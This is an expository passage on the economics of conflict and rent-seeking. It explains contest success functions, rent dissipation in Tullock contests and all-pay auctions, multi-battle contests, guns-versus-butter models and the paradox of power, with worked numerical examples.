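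A higher m means that luck varies less. In half of all contests, the luckier side's luck is more than 9 times as good as the other's if m is 0.5, 3 times if m is 1, about 1.7 times if m is 2, and 1.25 times if m is 5. A side with half its rival's money needs luck more than twice as good to win, which happens in a third of contests when m is 1 but in 3 per cent when m is 5.

If luck adds to spending instead of multiplying it, a suitable distribution of luck gives the difference form. Ewerhart and Sun consider additive luck just as plausible as multiplicative luck in some applications. For example, a storm that sinks a tenth of any fleet multiplies the fleet's strength by 0.9, while a captured codebook worth ten ships to either navy adds the same amount to a small fleet as to a large one.

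Luck here means everything that affects the result but is missing from G. If a historian counts only soldiers, then good generals and high morale are part of luck, and the contest will look less decisive (m will be lower) than if the measure of strength included them.

In contests over inventions, m can have a different meaning. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which firms pay for experiments and the firm with the best design gets the patent. Every experiment is equally likely to yield the best design, so a firm that runs 100 of the 150 experiments wins two-thirds of the time, as in the ratio form with m = 1. The prize is not a pure rent, because more experiments lead to a better winning design.

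Baye and Hoppe also modelled a race in which the first firm to make a discovery wins a fixed prize. Spending G raises a firm's chance of making the discovery in any given month. If that chance is proportional to Gᵐ and the firms do not mind waiting, their odds of winning follow the ratio form. The exponent m describes the returns to research spending, so when m is 0.5, a firm has to spend four times as much to make discoveries twice as fast. The equivalence holds only if m is at most 1 and the prize is not too large.

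### Built-in advantages, headstarts and draws

In the formulas so far, rivals with equal arms have equal chances. A defender behind a wall may do better than that, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas add an asymmetry parameter, φ, to allow for it:

p₁ = φG₁ᵐ / (φG₁ᵐ + (1 − φ)G₂ᵐ)

The parameter φ is the first rival's chance of winning when both have the same arms. If φ is 0.75 and m is 1, a defender with 50 units of arms has a 60 per cent chance of beating an attacker with 100. In court, a judge's prior belief can play the same role. Jia and colleagues describe a model in which the judge weighs the evidence that each side has paid to gather, and the side the judge already favours needs less of it. The organiser of a contest can also choose φ. To make the contestants spend as much as possible, the organiser can favour the one who values the prize less, because both spend less when the contest is lopsided.

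Another kind of advantage is a headstart, which amounts to free raffle tickets. Unlike φ, it matters less as both rivals spend more. Suppose m is 1 and one rival has 50 free tickets. If both spend 50, that rival has 100 tickets against 50 and a 67 per cent chance of winning. If both spend 1,000, its chance falls to 51 per cent. With φ at 0.67 and no headstart, its chance would be 67 per cent at either level. A headstart is therefore a better description of an early lead that rivals can eventually outspend, while φ better describes a lasting difference in how well each side uses its money.

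The axioms behind the ratio form rule out headstarts, because they require the odds to stay the same when everyone doubles their spending. Yu replaces this with a weaker requirement, that the harm two contestants' spending does to each other's chances stay in the same proportion. Suppose three contestants have one free ticket each, and A buys two more, B one more and C none. A then has three of the six tickets. If they all double their spending, A has five of nine, so the odds have changed. Before the doubling, A's spending makes B's chance a third lower than if A had spent nothing, and B's spending makes A's chance a sixth lower. After it, the reductions are four-ninths and two-ninths, so A still harms B twice as much as B harms A.

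Together with the independence axioms and the rule that more spending helps, this requirement leads to f(Gᵢ) = bᵢ + aᵢGᵢᵐ. Here bᵢ is rival i's headstart and aᵢ is the weight of its spending, which plays the same role as φ. The ratio form is the special case in which nobody has a headstart. Yu's result gives a foundation to a formula that economists had often used without one. It also shows that leaving out headstarts means assuming that a contestant who spends nothing has no effect on who wins.

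A contest may also end without a winner. One way to allow for this is to add a constant, s, to the denominator of the formula. With m = 1 and s = 50, rivals who spend 100 and 50 win with chances of 50 and 25 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of a draw. If they spend 1,000 and 500, the chance of a draw falls to about 3 per cent. This version suits a research race in which all the firms may fail if they spend too little.

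In wars, stalemates do not seem to disappear as armies grow. In a second formula by Jia, the war is a draw whenever the two sides' performances are too close, and the probability of a draw depends on the ratio of the armies' sizes, not on how large they are. Under this formula, two armies of a million men are as likely to draw as two armies of a thousand.

### Decisiveness and offensive advantage

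Some scholars of international relations speak of "offence dominance" when a small change in resources has a large effect on the military odds. In the notation used here, that is high decisiveness. In its more literal sense, offensive advantage means that an attacker does better than a defender with the same arms, which is a matter of φ. A technology can combine either value of m with an advantage for either side. The table gives the defender's chance of holding out, in per cent:

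| | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in advantage, equal arms | 50 | 50 |
| No built-in advantage, attacker has twice the arms | 33 | 3 |
| Defender favoured (φ = 0.75), equal arms | 75 | 75 |
| Defender favoured (φ = 0.75), attacker has twice the arms | 60 | 9 |

With equal arms, the odds depend only on φ, not on m. If the attacker has twice the defender's arms, a defender with the same built-in advantage is likely to hold out when m is 1 but almost sure to lose when m is 5. An attacker needs three times this defender's arms for an even chance when m is 1, but only a quarter more arms than the defender when m is 5. Fearon's arms race, where an attacker needs a fixed multiple of the defender's arms to win, combines extreme decisiveness with an advantage for the defence.

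A higher m increases the reward for outspending a rival, for attacker and defender alike, whereas a shift in φ towards the attacker increases the reward for striking first, even if neither side has bought more arms. Fortifications mainly change φ, while more reliable weapons may raise m for both sides. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, therefore treats the offence–defence balance as a separate parameter when studying its effect on states' welfare.

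### What battles reveal about m

The theory of these functions is well developed, but few researchers have estimated them. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reviews the attempts to do so for warfare. Most of the work on individual battles uses a database that military historians compiled on engagements between 1600 and 1989.

Sung-Ha Hwang (2012), in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, constructed a general contest success function that includes both the ratio form and the difference form. One of its parameters is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. He fitted the function to 315 battles of seventeenth-century Europe and estimated this parameter at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which clearly favours the ratio form. The practical gain was small, however, as Hwang could identify the winner in 68 per cent of the battles with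 the ratio form and 65 per cent with the difference form.

Hwang's estimates of m vary widely. For the seventeenth-century battles m was about 0.7, so an army twice the size of its enemy would win 62 per cent of the time. For 188 engagements of the Second World War it was about 3.4, so a side with twice its enemy's "combat power" would win 91 per cent of the time. The higher estimate does not necessarily mean that industrial warfare left less to chance, because the two estimates use different measures of strength. The first uses numbers of soldiers, but the database gives no absolute numbers for most Second World War battles, so the second uses ratios of combat power. If combat power includes factors whose effects look like luck when only soldiers are counted, m will be higher even if warfare has not changed.

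The historians also knew who had won when they rated each army's morale and leadership, and may have rated the winners too highly. Jia and Skaperdas cite work by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam that found this bias to be mild, since few of the ratings were strongly related to victory. But in a study by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt, superior leadership raised an attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points, while raising the ratio of attacking to defending forces by one, for example from two to three, added only about 5. The difference could mean that leadership matters far more than numbers, or that hindsight has inflated its effect.

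The result can also affect the spending. A commander who is losing may withdraw troops, and one who is winning may send some elsewhere, so the forces recorded for a battle partly reflect how it went. Commanders also choose when to fight. If a small army fights only when it has the better ground, numbers will seem to matter less than they do.

Sports provide cleaner data. Jia compared the formulas on American professional basketball. He left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players, and games after 31 March, when some teams had nothing left to play for. The data favoured the probit form, which is closely related to the difference form and assumes that luck follows a bell curve. In other fields, researchers have found these formulas almost impossible to tell apart. A 1965 comparison favoured the probit form on several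 data sets, and a 1966 comparison favoured the logistic form on all six it examined.

An estimate of m from one period also may not hold in another. Rotte and Schmidt divide warfare since 1600 into seven technological eras, and m may differ in each. There is no record from which to estimate m for a contest with weapons or technologies that nobody has yet used against a rival.

This uncertainty affects every calculation of how much rivals will spend. When both sides have G units of arms, one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by about m/(4G). The incentive to spend is therefore proportional to m, and is almost five times as strong at m = 3.4 as at m = 0.7. Many models set m to 1 or less, often because this guarantees an equilibrium in which each rival chooses a definite amount, but Hwang's estimate for the Second World War is far above 1. A dissipation ratio calculated with m = 1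 could be badly wrong for a contest in which a small lead is usually enough to win.

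## How much of a fixed prize rivals spend to win it

Posner assumed that rivals spend exactly what the prize is worth, which is called full dissipation. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) also attributes this claim to Krueger and others. Suppose ten firms each spend 9 on an equal chance of a licence worth 100. Each expects to gain 10 − 9 = 1, so an eleventh firm has a reason to join. Firms keep joining until the expected profit is gone, at which point their combined spending is 100.

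This result holds only if anyone can join. The rivals must also be identical, because a firm with better connections would still make a profit when the last newcomer only breaks even. They must be risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, so they value a one-in-ten chance of 100 at 10. Finally, their spending must be sunk, meaning they can't recover it whether they win or lose.

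If rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth, researchers can infer the waste from the prize's value alone, as Hillman and Samet (1987) point out in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*. Tullock objected that this claim could "explain too much", because rivals often seem to spend far less than the prize is worth. Economists call this gap the Tullock paradox. His 1980 formula offers one explanation, at least for prizes of fixed value. A harvest is not such a prize, because it shrinks when farmers arm instead of sowing.

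### What equal rivals spend

Suppose n identical rivals compete for a prize worth V, and the odds follow the ratio form with decisiveness m. If a rival spends G and has a chance p of winning, one more unit of spending raises that chance by m × p(1 − p)/G. When all rivals spend the same, p is 1/n, and the increase is m(n − 1)/(n²G). Each rival keeps adding until this increase, multiplied by the value of the prize, equals the 1 that the extra unit costs:

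V × m(n − 1)/(n²G) = 1, so G = m(n − 1)V/n²

Multiplying G by n gives the total, and dividing by V gives the dissipation ratio:

dissipation ratio = m(n − 1)/n

The table shows the ratio in per cent.

| Rivals | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 | m = 2 | Highest m for which the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 33 | 67 | 100 | – | 1.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | – | – | 1.11 |
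| 100 | 50 | 99 | – | – | 1.01 |

With m = 1 and a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in total, while ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 in total. Adding rivals therefore lowers what each one spends but raises the total. The claim of full dissipation, that rivals together spend the whole value of the prize, is nearly right for ten rivals but overstates the total by 50 when there are only two.

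The formula holds only while m is at most n/(n − 1). Above that, the formula has each rival spending more than its chance of winning is worth. With two rivals and m = 3, for example, each would spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100. Either could do better by spending nothing, so this is not an equilibrium. Tullock published numerical examples in which total spending exceeded the prize, although he saw that they were inconsistent with equilibrium. When MBA students played the game with m = 3, they did not overspend on average, which was closer to equilibrium than the formula's result. Tullock suggested that they "do not understand the game", as Baye, Kovenock and De Vries recount in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*.

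When m is below 1, rivals together spend less than the full value of the prize, however many of them compete. With m = 0.5, they never spend more than half of it. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that a contest with m below 1 is equivalent to one with m = 1 in which each extra unit of effort costs a rival more than the last. If the cost rises with the square of effort, the result is the same as with m = 0.5.

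This result depends on how the odds respond to very small amounts of spending. Under the ratio form with m below 1, the first penny has an enormous effect. Cornes and Hartley show that when the first penny has only a limited effect, many equal rivals together spend almost as much as the prize is worth, even with diminishing returns to further spending. Estimates of m from large armies would not show which case applies to many small competitors.

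### Why the best response turns down

In Richardson's equations, a rival's arms always push a country to arm more. In a contest for a fixed prize, they do so only up to a point. With two rivals, m = 1 and V = 100, A's best response to B's spending is √(100 × G_B) − G_B:

| B spends | 1 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's best response | 9 | 16 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 16 | 0 |

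If B spends very little, A can win without spending much. As B spends more, A does best to spend more too, until B's spending reaches 25. Beyond that, each extra unit improves A's odds so little that A does better to spend less, and if B spends 100, A spends nothing. Corchón notes that because best responses rise and then fall, theorems about games in which they only rise or only fall do not apply.

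The rivals' spending cannot escalate without limit, because the prize is worth only 100. If B starts at 4 and the two take turns to respond, A spends 16, B moves to 24, and A then spends almost exactly 25. At that point the curve is flat, so a small change in one side's spending on arms produces almost no reaction from the other. A statistical test for such reactions could therefore find none between equal rivals, even if each is arming only because of the other.

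### When the highest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, no fixed pair of budgets is an equilibrium. If both rivals spent 60, either could spend 61 and win for certain. If one spent 60 and the other 40, the loser would be better off spending nothing, but the winner could then cut its spending almost to zero, which would give the loser a reason to spend again. Hillman and Samet show that equal rivals must use a mixed strategy, meaning that each chooses how much to spend at random according to fixed probabilities.

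Suppose two rivals, A and B, compete for a prize of 100, and each spends a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. If B does this, A wins with probability 0.3 by spending 30 and with probability 0.8 by spending 80. In both cases A's expected winnings equal A's spending. The same is true of any other amount in the range, so A expects no profit and may as well choose at random too. Each spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the whole value of the prize.

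The same holds for any number of equal rivals. With n rivals, the probability that a rival spends no more than x is (x/V) to the power 1/(n − 1), and each spends V/n on average. With ten rivals, each spends less than 0.2% of the prize about half the time, but occasionally spends a large amount. In *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996), Baye, Kovenock and de Vries found many other equilibria with three or more equal rivals, including some in which a few stay out, but average total spending equals the prize in all of them. If the highest spender is certain to win, full dissipation therefore does not require free entry.

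Governments rarely set their budgets at random, but the same pattern of spending can arise without randomising if each rival has a limited budget whose size the others do not know. Baye and colleagues attribute this result to Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale. Baye and colleagues also calculate that the rivals' combined spending exceeds the value of the prize in 50 per cent of auctions with two equal rivals and in 44 per cent with a very large number of rivals, although average combined spending never exceeds it.

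Contests with m between 2 and infinity also have mixed equilibria. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries proved in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that in these equilibria two rivals together never spend more than the prize on average. José Alcalde and Matthias Dahm later found that whenever m is at least 2, at least one equilibrium has the same average spending as the all-pay auction. For two equal rivals, the dissipation ratio therefore rises in proportion to m until it reaches 1 at m = 2, and can stay at 1 for any higher m. Hwang's two estimates of m for warfare, 0.7 and 3.4, would imply ratios of 0.35 and 1.

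Other contest success functions can behave differently. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) analyses one in which waste is greatest at a moderate level of competitive pressure and falls once the rivals start to randomise.

### Unequal rivals

Now suppose A values the oilfield at 100 and B values it at only 25, perhaps because B has no refineries. With m = 1, each side arms until one more unit is worth what it costs:

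100 × G_B/(G_A + G_B)² = 1 for A, and 25 × G_A/(G_A + G_B)² = 1 for B

Both conditions hold only if A spends four times as much as B. In the solution, A spends 16 and B spends 4, and A wins 80 per cent of the time. Their total spending is 20, compared with 50 if both valued the field at 100.

When its rival spends more, the stronger side, A, does best to spend more too, while the weaker side, B, does best to spend less. If B raised its spending from 4 to 5, A's best response would rise from 16 to 17.4. If A raised its spending from 16 to 20, B's best response would fall from 4 to 2.4.

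A difference in efficiency has a similar effect. If both sides value the field at 100, but A's money buys four times as much military strength as B's, Cornes and Hartley's formula gives a dissipation ratio of 0.32, with each side spending 16.

In the all-pay auction, B will never spend more than 25, so A has no reason to either. A picks an amount between 0 and 25 at random and spends 12.5 on average. B stays out three-quarters of the time and otherwise picks an amount the same way A does, so it spends about 3.1 on average. Together they spend about 15.6. If both valued the field at 25, they would spend an average of 25 in total. Making the field more valuable to A lowers total spending because it discourages B. In the Tullock contest with m = 1, the same change raises total spending from 12.5 to 20, although spending still falls as a share of A's valuation.

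Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, shows that the result for the auction depends on each side knowing the other's valuation. If valuations are private and one of two equal rivals becomes slightly stronger, both spend more. Spending relative to their average valuation then barely changes, whereas with full information it falls at once. When one side is far stronger, the two versions give the same result, and the weaker side spends almost nothing. A large, visible inequality therefore restrains spending more dependably than a small or uncertain one.

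Equal rivals would both gain from splitting the prize and disarming, but when rivals are unequal, the stronger side can prefer to compete. In the example with m = 1, A expects a net 64 from competing (80 in expected winnings minus 16 in spending) but only 50 from half the field, so A would refuse to split it. Corchón calculates that the stronger side prefers the contest whenever it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival does.

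Weak rivals may not take part. With m = 1, a newcomer gains by spending only if it values the prize at more than the others' total spending. Two rivals who each value a prize at 100 spend 50 in total, so a third who values it at 40 stays out. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses this effect to explain why so few groups lobby for political favours, and why they spend so little compared with what the favours are worth.

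The explanation fails when there are many strong rivals. Cornes and Hartley show that as their number grows, they crowd out the weaker ones and the contest becomes almost the same as one between equals. Spending stays low when the strongest contender is far ahead of the second strongest, and adding many weak challengers makes little difference. Baye and colleagues found that in an all-pay auction between one strong rival and several equally weak ones, total spending is highest when only one of the weak rivals takes part.

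### What keeps the number of rivals down

Tullock's formula takes the number of rivals as given. If only two firms compete for a licence, something must be keeping others out. If that is the cost of entering, it should be counted in the total spent on the prize.

Suppose entry costs 4, the prize is worth 100, and m = 1. Firms enter as long as they can recover the entry cost, so five enter. They spend 80 in the contest and 20 on entering, which uses up the whole prize. If entry costs 1, ten firms enter and spend 90 in the contest and 10 on entering. If entry costs 1 and m is 0.5, fifty firms enter and spend only 49 in the contest, but they spend another 50 on entering. Cornes and Hartley prove that as the cost of entry approaches zero, total spending, including entry costs, approaches the full value of the prize, even when spending in the contest alone would leave much of it intact.

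Higher entry costs can reduce the total waste. At an entry cost of 12, two firms enter and waste 74 between them. At 26, a second firm could not recover its money, so only one enters, and it wins the prize while wasting only the 26. Corchón treats the cost of entry as the income a contender gives up by not doing productive work, so a slump in the productive economy lowers that cost and draws more people into the contest.

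Full dissipation is therefore a reasonable approximation when anyone can join cheaply, but a poor one when something other than money limits who can compete. Hillman and Samet mention connections within a bureaucracy and the advantages of an incumbent. For two states that border the same oilfield, the barrier is geography. In such cases, waste depends mainly on m and how equal the rivals are.

### Cautious rivals and divisible prizes

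Risk-averse rivals dislike spending resources on a prize they may not win. Hillman and Samet prove that, in an all-pay auction, the combined spending of such rivals is on average less than the value of the prize, however many compete.

Rivals who divide the prize spend as much as rivals who compete for all of it, as long as half the prize is worth half as much as the whole. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) considers rivals for whom each additional dollar is worth less than the last. If two such rivals value a share of z dollars as much as 10√z dollars of effort, together they spend $5 on a prize of $2, or 2.5 times the prize, but only $50 on a prize of $200, or a quarter of the prize.

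Dickson and colleagues suggest that this could explain both the Tullock paradox and overspending in laboratory contests, where prizes are small. But the contestants overspend only in money terms. Each rival in the example gets $1 of the small prize, which is worth $10 of effort to it, and gives up $2.50. Neither regrets taking part, and their spending is a quarter of the prize's value to them in both cases.

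### When rivals spend more than the prize is worth

Risk-neutral rivals who can stay out at no cost never spend more than the prize between them on average. Each could spend nothing and get nothing, so none will accept an expected loss. Their expected gains add up to the prize minus their expected total spending, so this difference cannot be negative.

The argument breaks down if losing costs more than the money already spent. Suppose the winner gets V = 100, but the loser forfeits something else worth L = 150, such as its independence. With a chance p of winning, a side that spends G expects:

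p × 100 − (1 − p) × 150 − G = p × 250 − 150 − G

A side's choices don't affect the 150 on the right, so each side competes as if the prize were V + L = 250. With m = 1, each spends a quarter of that, or 62.5. Their total spending of 125 exceeds the actual prize of 100, for a dissipation ratio of 1.25. Each side expects to lose 87.5, but a side that refused to arm would lose 150.

For two equal rivals with m = 1, total spending exceeds the prize V whenever the forfeit L is greater than V. In an all-pay auction, it does so on average for any L above zero, and in this example the total would average 250. Whether spending can exceed the prize this way depends on whether a rival can avoid the forfeit by withdrawing. A firm can usually choose not to bid for a licence, but a country cannot move away from a neighbour that threatens to conquer it.

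Spending can also be higher if rivals care about relative success. In *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests*, survival depends on doing better than others, and the usual limit on average spending no longer applies. For example, suppose each of two rivals wants to maximise the difference between its own gain and the other's. Winning a prize of 100 also denies 100 to the other, so each competes as if the prize were worth 200. With m = 1 they spend 50 each, which uses up the whole prize, and with m = 1.5 they spend 150 in total.

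Finally, too many rivals may enter by mistake. If ten firms each pay an entry cost of 4 when there is room for only five, they spend 130 in total, 90 in the contest and 40 on entry, for a prize of 100. Hillman and Samet describe a model by Richard Higgins, William Shughart and Tollison in which firms decide at random whether to enter. In that model such mistakes cancel out, and total spending equals the prize on average.

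### Contests decided over many battles

Wars, lawsuits and struggles over technical standards often consist of many separate battles. A longer contest gives the rivals more occasions to spend, but whether they use up more of the prize depends on whether an early lead lasts, as Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*.

Two equal rivals fight a best-of-three contest for a prize of V = 100, with m = 1 in each battle. If each wins one of the first two battles, the third is an ordinary contest for 100, in which each side spends 25 and expects to gain 25. If A wins the first battle, it has 75 at stake in the second, because winning would give it the full 100 and losing would leave it with the 25 it expects from a deciding battle. B has only 25 at stake, because a win would only take it to the deciding battle. A spends about 14 and B about 5,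 and A wins the second battle three times out of four. The side that is behind spends less because it has less to gain, and the leader can then spend less too, which economists call the discouragement effect. Over the whole contest, the rivals together spend 64 on average, which is more than the 50 they would spend on a single battle but well short of the prize.

In a tug-of-war, the prize goes to the first side to get a certain number of victories ahead. Deng and colleagues compare this with a contest in which a side must win a certain number of battles in a row. With m = 1, their equilibrium conditions give the following dissipation ratios, in per cent:

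| Number required | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tug-of-war (victories ahead) | 50 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Consecutive victories | 50 | 68 | 78 | 84 |

Requiring a longer lead in the tug-of-war has almost no effect on spending. A side two victories ahead wins the next battle 98 per cent of the time, even if it needs a lead of a thousand, because its opponent has almost given up. In the other contest, one defeat wipes out the leader's run and puts the opponent ahead. The side behind therefore keeps fighting, and spending approaches the full value of the prize as the required run gets longer.

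In both the tug-of-war and the best-of-three contest, the order of victories does not matter, so an early win counts as much as a late one. Deng and colleagues prove that equal rivals in such contests leave part of the prize unspent, however long the contest is. They also prove that rivals spend almost the whole prize only if neither side's dominance lasts, meaning that the contest is almost certain to pass through moments when A's prospects are worth next to nothing and others when B's are. Even a tug-of-war meets this condition if winning requires a long lead and the score has a fixed chance of returning to zero after each battle.

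Changes in technology can have the same effect as these resets. In another of their models, an incumbent firm has a large advantage over its challenger, but occasional shocks force it to defend its position. Over enough rounds, the incumbent is almost certain to be overthrown, so the challenger never gives up and the two firms together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth. Deng and colleagues cite smartphones ending Nokia's dominance and digital cameras ending Kodak's as examples. The comparison is loose because the model awards a single prize at the end, whereas Nokia and Kodak earned profits for as long as they led.

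## Producing or seizing: guns-versus-butter models

Rivals often fight over things they produce themselves, such as grain or cattle, so the prize shrinks as they arm. Economists call resources put into appropriation "guns" and resources put into useful production "butter". In a guns-versus-butter model, each rival decides how to divide its resources between the two. The standard version is Hirshleifer's.

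Suppose two rivals have R units of resources each, and one unit produces either one unit of arms or one unit of output. Their combined output is the prize. Their arms determine each one's chance of winning all of it, or its share. If both have G units of arms, the prize is worth 2(R − G). One more unit of arms then has two effects on its owner:

- It raises the owner's chance of winning by m/(4G), which is worth m/(4G) × 2(R − G) = m(R − G)/(2G).
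- It shrinks the prize by one unit. This costs the owner ½, because it had an even chance of winning that unit.

Each rival adds arms until the gain equals the cost:

m(R − G)/(2G) = ½, so G = mR/(m + 1)

With m = 1 and R = 100, each rival puts 50 into arms. Their combined output is 100, and each expects to get 50 of it. Without arms, each could have had 100.

With n rivals, one more unit of arms raises the owner's chance by m(n − 1)/(n²G), the prize is n(R − G), and the owner's expected loss from the smaller prize is 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the share of resources that goes into arms:

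G/R = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1))

The table shows this share in per cent.

| Rivals | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 50 | 67 |
| 3 | 50 | 67 | 80 |
| 10 | 82 | 90 | 95 |

When m is 1, these figures equal the dissipation ratios for a fixed prize. At other values of m they differ because of two opposing effects. A rival that makes a gun bears only part of the lost output, since the others would have received the rest, and this encourages arming. But the prize also shrinks as everyone arms, which discourages it. With two rivals and m = 0.5, the share going to arms is 33 per cent, against 25 for a fixed prize. With m = 2 it is 67 per cent, against 100. The formula also has no upper limit on m, because no rival would put everything into arms if that left nothing to win.

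The prize's value, V, depends on how much the rivals arm, so the dissipation ratio can be defined in two ways. If V is the output they could have produced without arms, the ratio equals the arms share in the table. If V is the output they actually produce, the ratio is m(n − 1), or 9 for ten rivals with m = 1. The first version measures waste better because it compares the rivals' situation with an enforceable peace.

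Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, points out that a newcomer to a guns-versus-butter contest brings resources as well as another claim, so the others lose less than they would in a contest for a fixed prize. With m = 1, raising the number of rivals from two to ten cuts each one's expected gain from a fixed prize of 100 from 25 to 1. If the rivals each have resources of 100 and fight over their own output instead, it falls from 50 to 10. The ten together produce only 100, which one of them could produce alone if it had no rivals. If m is above 1, every newcomer lowers total output.

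### Growth and cheaper weapons

In this model, rivals waste the same share of their income on conflict when they both become richer, because R cancels out of the arms share. If both rivals' resources double from 100 to 200 and m is 1, each puts 100 into arms instead of 50, which is still half. Better production methods don't lower the share either. If every unit of resources yields twice as much output, the prize doubles, but so does the output given up for each unit of arms. With a fixed prize, spending on arms stays the same as the rivals grow richer, so it becomes a smaller share of their resources.

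Cheaper weapons do not reduce the waste either, because total spending in Hausken's model does not depend on the price of a weapon. If weapons cost 1 unit of resources each, two rivals with resources of 100 and m = 1 buy 50 each. If the price falls to ½, each buys 100 and still spends 50. Each weapon now changes the odds half as much, because the other side has twice as many. If the price falls to ½ for only one side, total spending is still 100, but that side spends 41 to its rival's 59 and wins 59 per cent of the time.

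Both properties depend on the ratio form, in which the odds stay the same when both sides double their arms. Under the difference form, each of two equal rivals spends R − b/k on arms, where b is the price of a weapon and k measures how strongly a lead affects the odds. If b/k exceeds R, neither buys any arms. The table shows the percentage spent on arms when k = 0.02.

| Resources of each rival | Price of a weapon | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form |
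|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 75 |
| 100 | ½ | 50 | 75 |

Under the difference form, growth and cheaper weapons both increase the share wasted. Peace is possible among poor rivals because an unarmed side keeps some chance of winning. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* describes a 1992 model by Skaperdas with the same feature. In that model, neither side arms if arms have little effect on the odds and the two sides are about equally productive. If their productivity differs more, only the less productive side arms, and it takes the larger share without a fight.

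The share also stays constant only if the prize and the rewards of honest work grow together. A rise in the price of oil makes an oilfield more valuable but hardly raises a farm worker's wage, so it should draw people into fighting. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite evidence that supports this. A study of Colombia by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that the 137 per cent rise in the price of oil between 1998 and 2005 led to 14 per cent more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality. A review of many such studies found that higher prices for resources that need much capital and little labour to produce tend to provoke conflict.

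Growth could reduce the waste in a way this model leaves out. A richer society may be able to afford better courts and police, which would make less of its output worth fighting over.

### The paradox of power

Suppose that A has resources of 120 and B has 80, with m = 1. In a world with secure property, A would be half as rich again as B. Under anarchy, the two end up equal. A unit of arms removes one unit from the common prize whichever side builds it, so both face the same trade-off, and both choose the same amount:

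G = (120 + 80)/4 = 50

A produces 70 and B produces 30. Each then has an even chance of winning the combined 100, or gets half of it. Compared with secure property, A loses 70 and B loses 30. B spends 63 per cent of its resources on arms, and A spends 42 per cent.

Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. He argued that the poorer side gains relatively more by taking than by producing, because B has little output of its own to lose and a large amount of A's to win. His examples were the Vietnam War and poor nomads who preyed on rich cities. The nomads fit the model better, because the United States and North Vietnam were not fighting over their combined output.

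Caruso distinguishes a strong form of the paradox, in which the two sides end up equal, from a weak form, in which the gap between them only narrows. With m = 1, the strong form holds until one side has three times the other's resources. Beyond that, the poorer side puts everything it has into arms and still cannot match the richer side:

| Resources (A, B) | Arms (A, B) | Final incomes (A, B) | Share of all resources spent on arms |
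|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 80 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50% |
| 150, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50% |
| 160, 40 | 49, 40 | 61, 49 | 45% |
| 180, 20 | 43, 20 | 94, 43 | 32% |

In the last two rows, B is better off than it would be if property were secure. With resources of 20, it could produce at most 20, but by arming it expects 43, so it would have no reason to welcome a court that protected property. Great inequality also reduces the total waste, because the poorer side runs out of resources and the richer side has less to guard against. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that Federico Sturzenegger and Mariano Tommasi found the same tendency in a model of economic growth.

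The strong form ends when the richer side has (m + 2)/m times the resources of the poorer side. This ratio is 5 when m is 0.5 but only 1.4 when m is 5, so in a very decisive contest even a modest lead in resources can drive the poorer side to put everything it has into fighting.

The strong form also depends on the two sides' outputs adding up. One side may have most of the land and the other most of the labour, so that each side's contribution is worth more when the other's is large. Suppose output is twice the square root of the product of the two contributions. With resources of 120 and 80, A now puts 56 into arms and B puts in 43, so A wins 57 per cent of the time. That is less than A's 60 per cent share of the resources, but A keeps a lead because its input is more plentiful, and moving a unit of it into arms reduces output by less than moving a unit of B's. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add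 that the richer side also gains power if the rivals are averse to risk.

### When the more productive side ends up poorer

A difference in productivity can do more than close a gap. It can put the more productive side behind. Suppose A and B both have resources of 100, but A turns each unit into four units of output and B turns each unit into one. They are equally good at making weapons. Each unit that A diverts to arms costs four units of output, while each unit that B diverts costs only one, so B arms more heavily. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the ratio is:

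G_B / G_A = (productivity of A / productivity of B)^(1/(m + 1))

With m = 1, this ratio is √4 = 2. A puts about 42 into arms and B about 83. Their combined output is 250, of which B expects two-thirds. The final incomes are 83 for A and 167 for B, whereas with secure property A would have had 400 and B 100.

In competitive markets with secure property, a worker or firm that contributes more generally earns more. In these models it earns less, because it gives up more by learning to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas connect this with the fact that, for much of history, kings, lords and knights lived better than the peasants who fed them. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, gives examples of less productive peoples conquering more productive ones, such as the invaders from Central Asia who repeatedly overran settled states from the Roman empires to China. The historian Ibn Khaldun built a theory of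 history on such conquests, in which the conquerors settle, grow soft and fall to the next wave of invaders.

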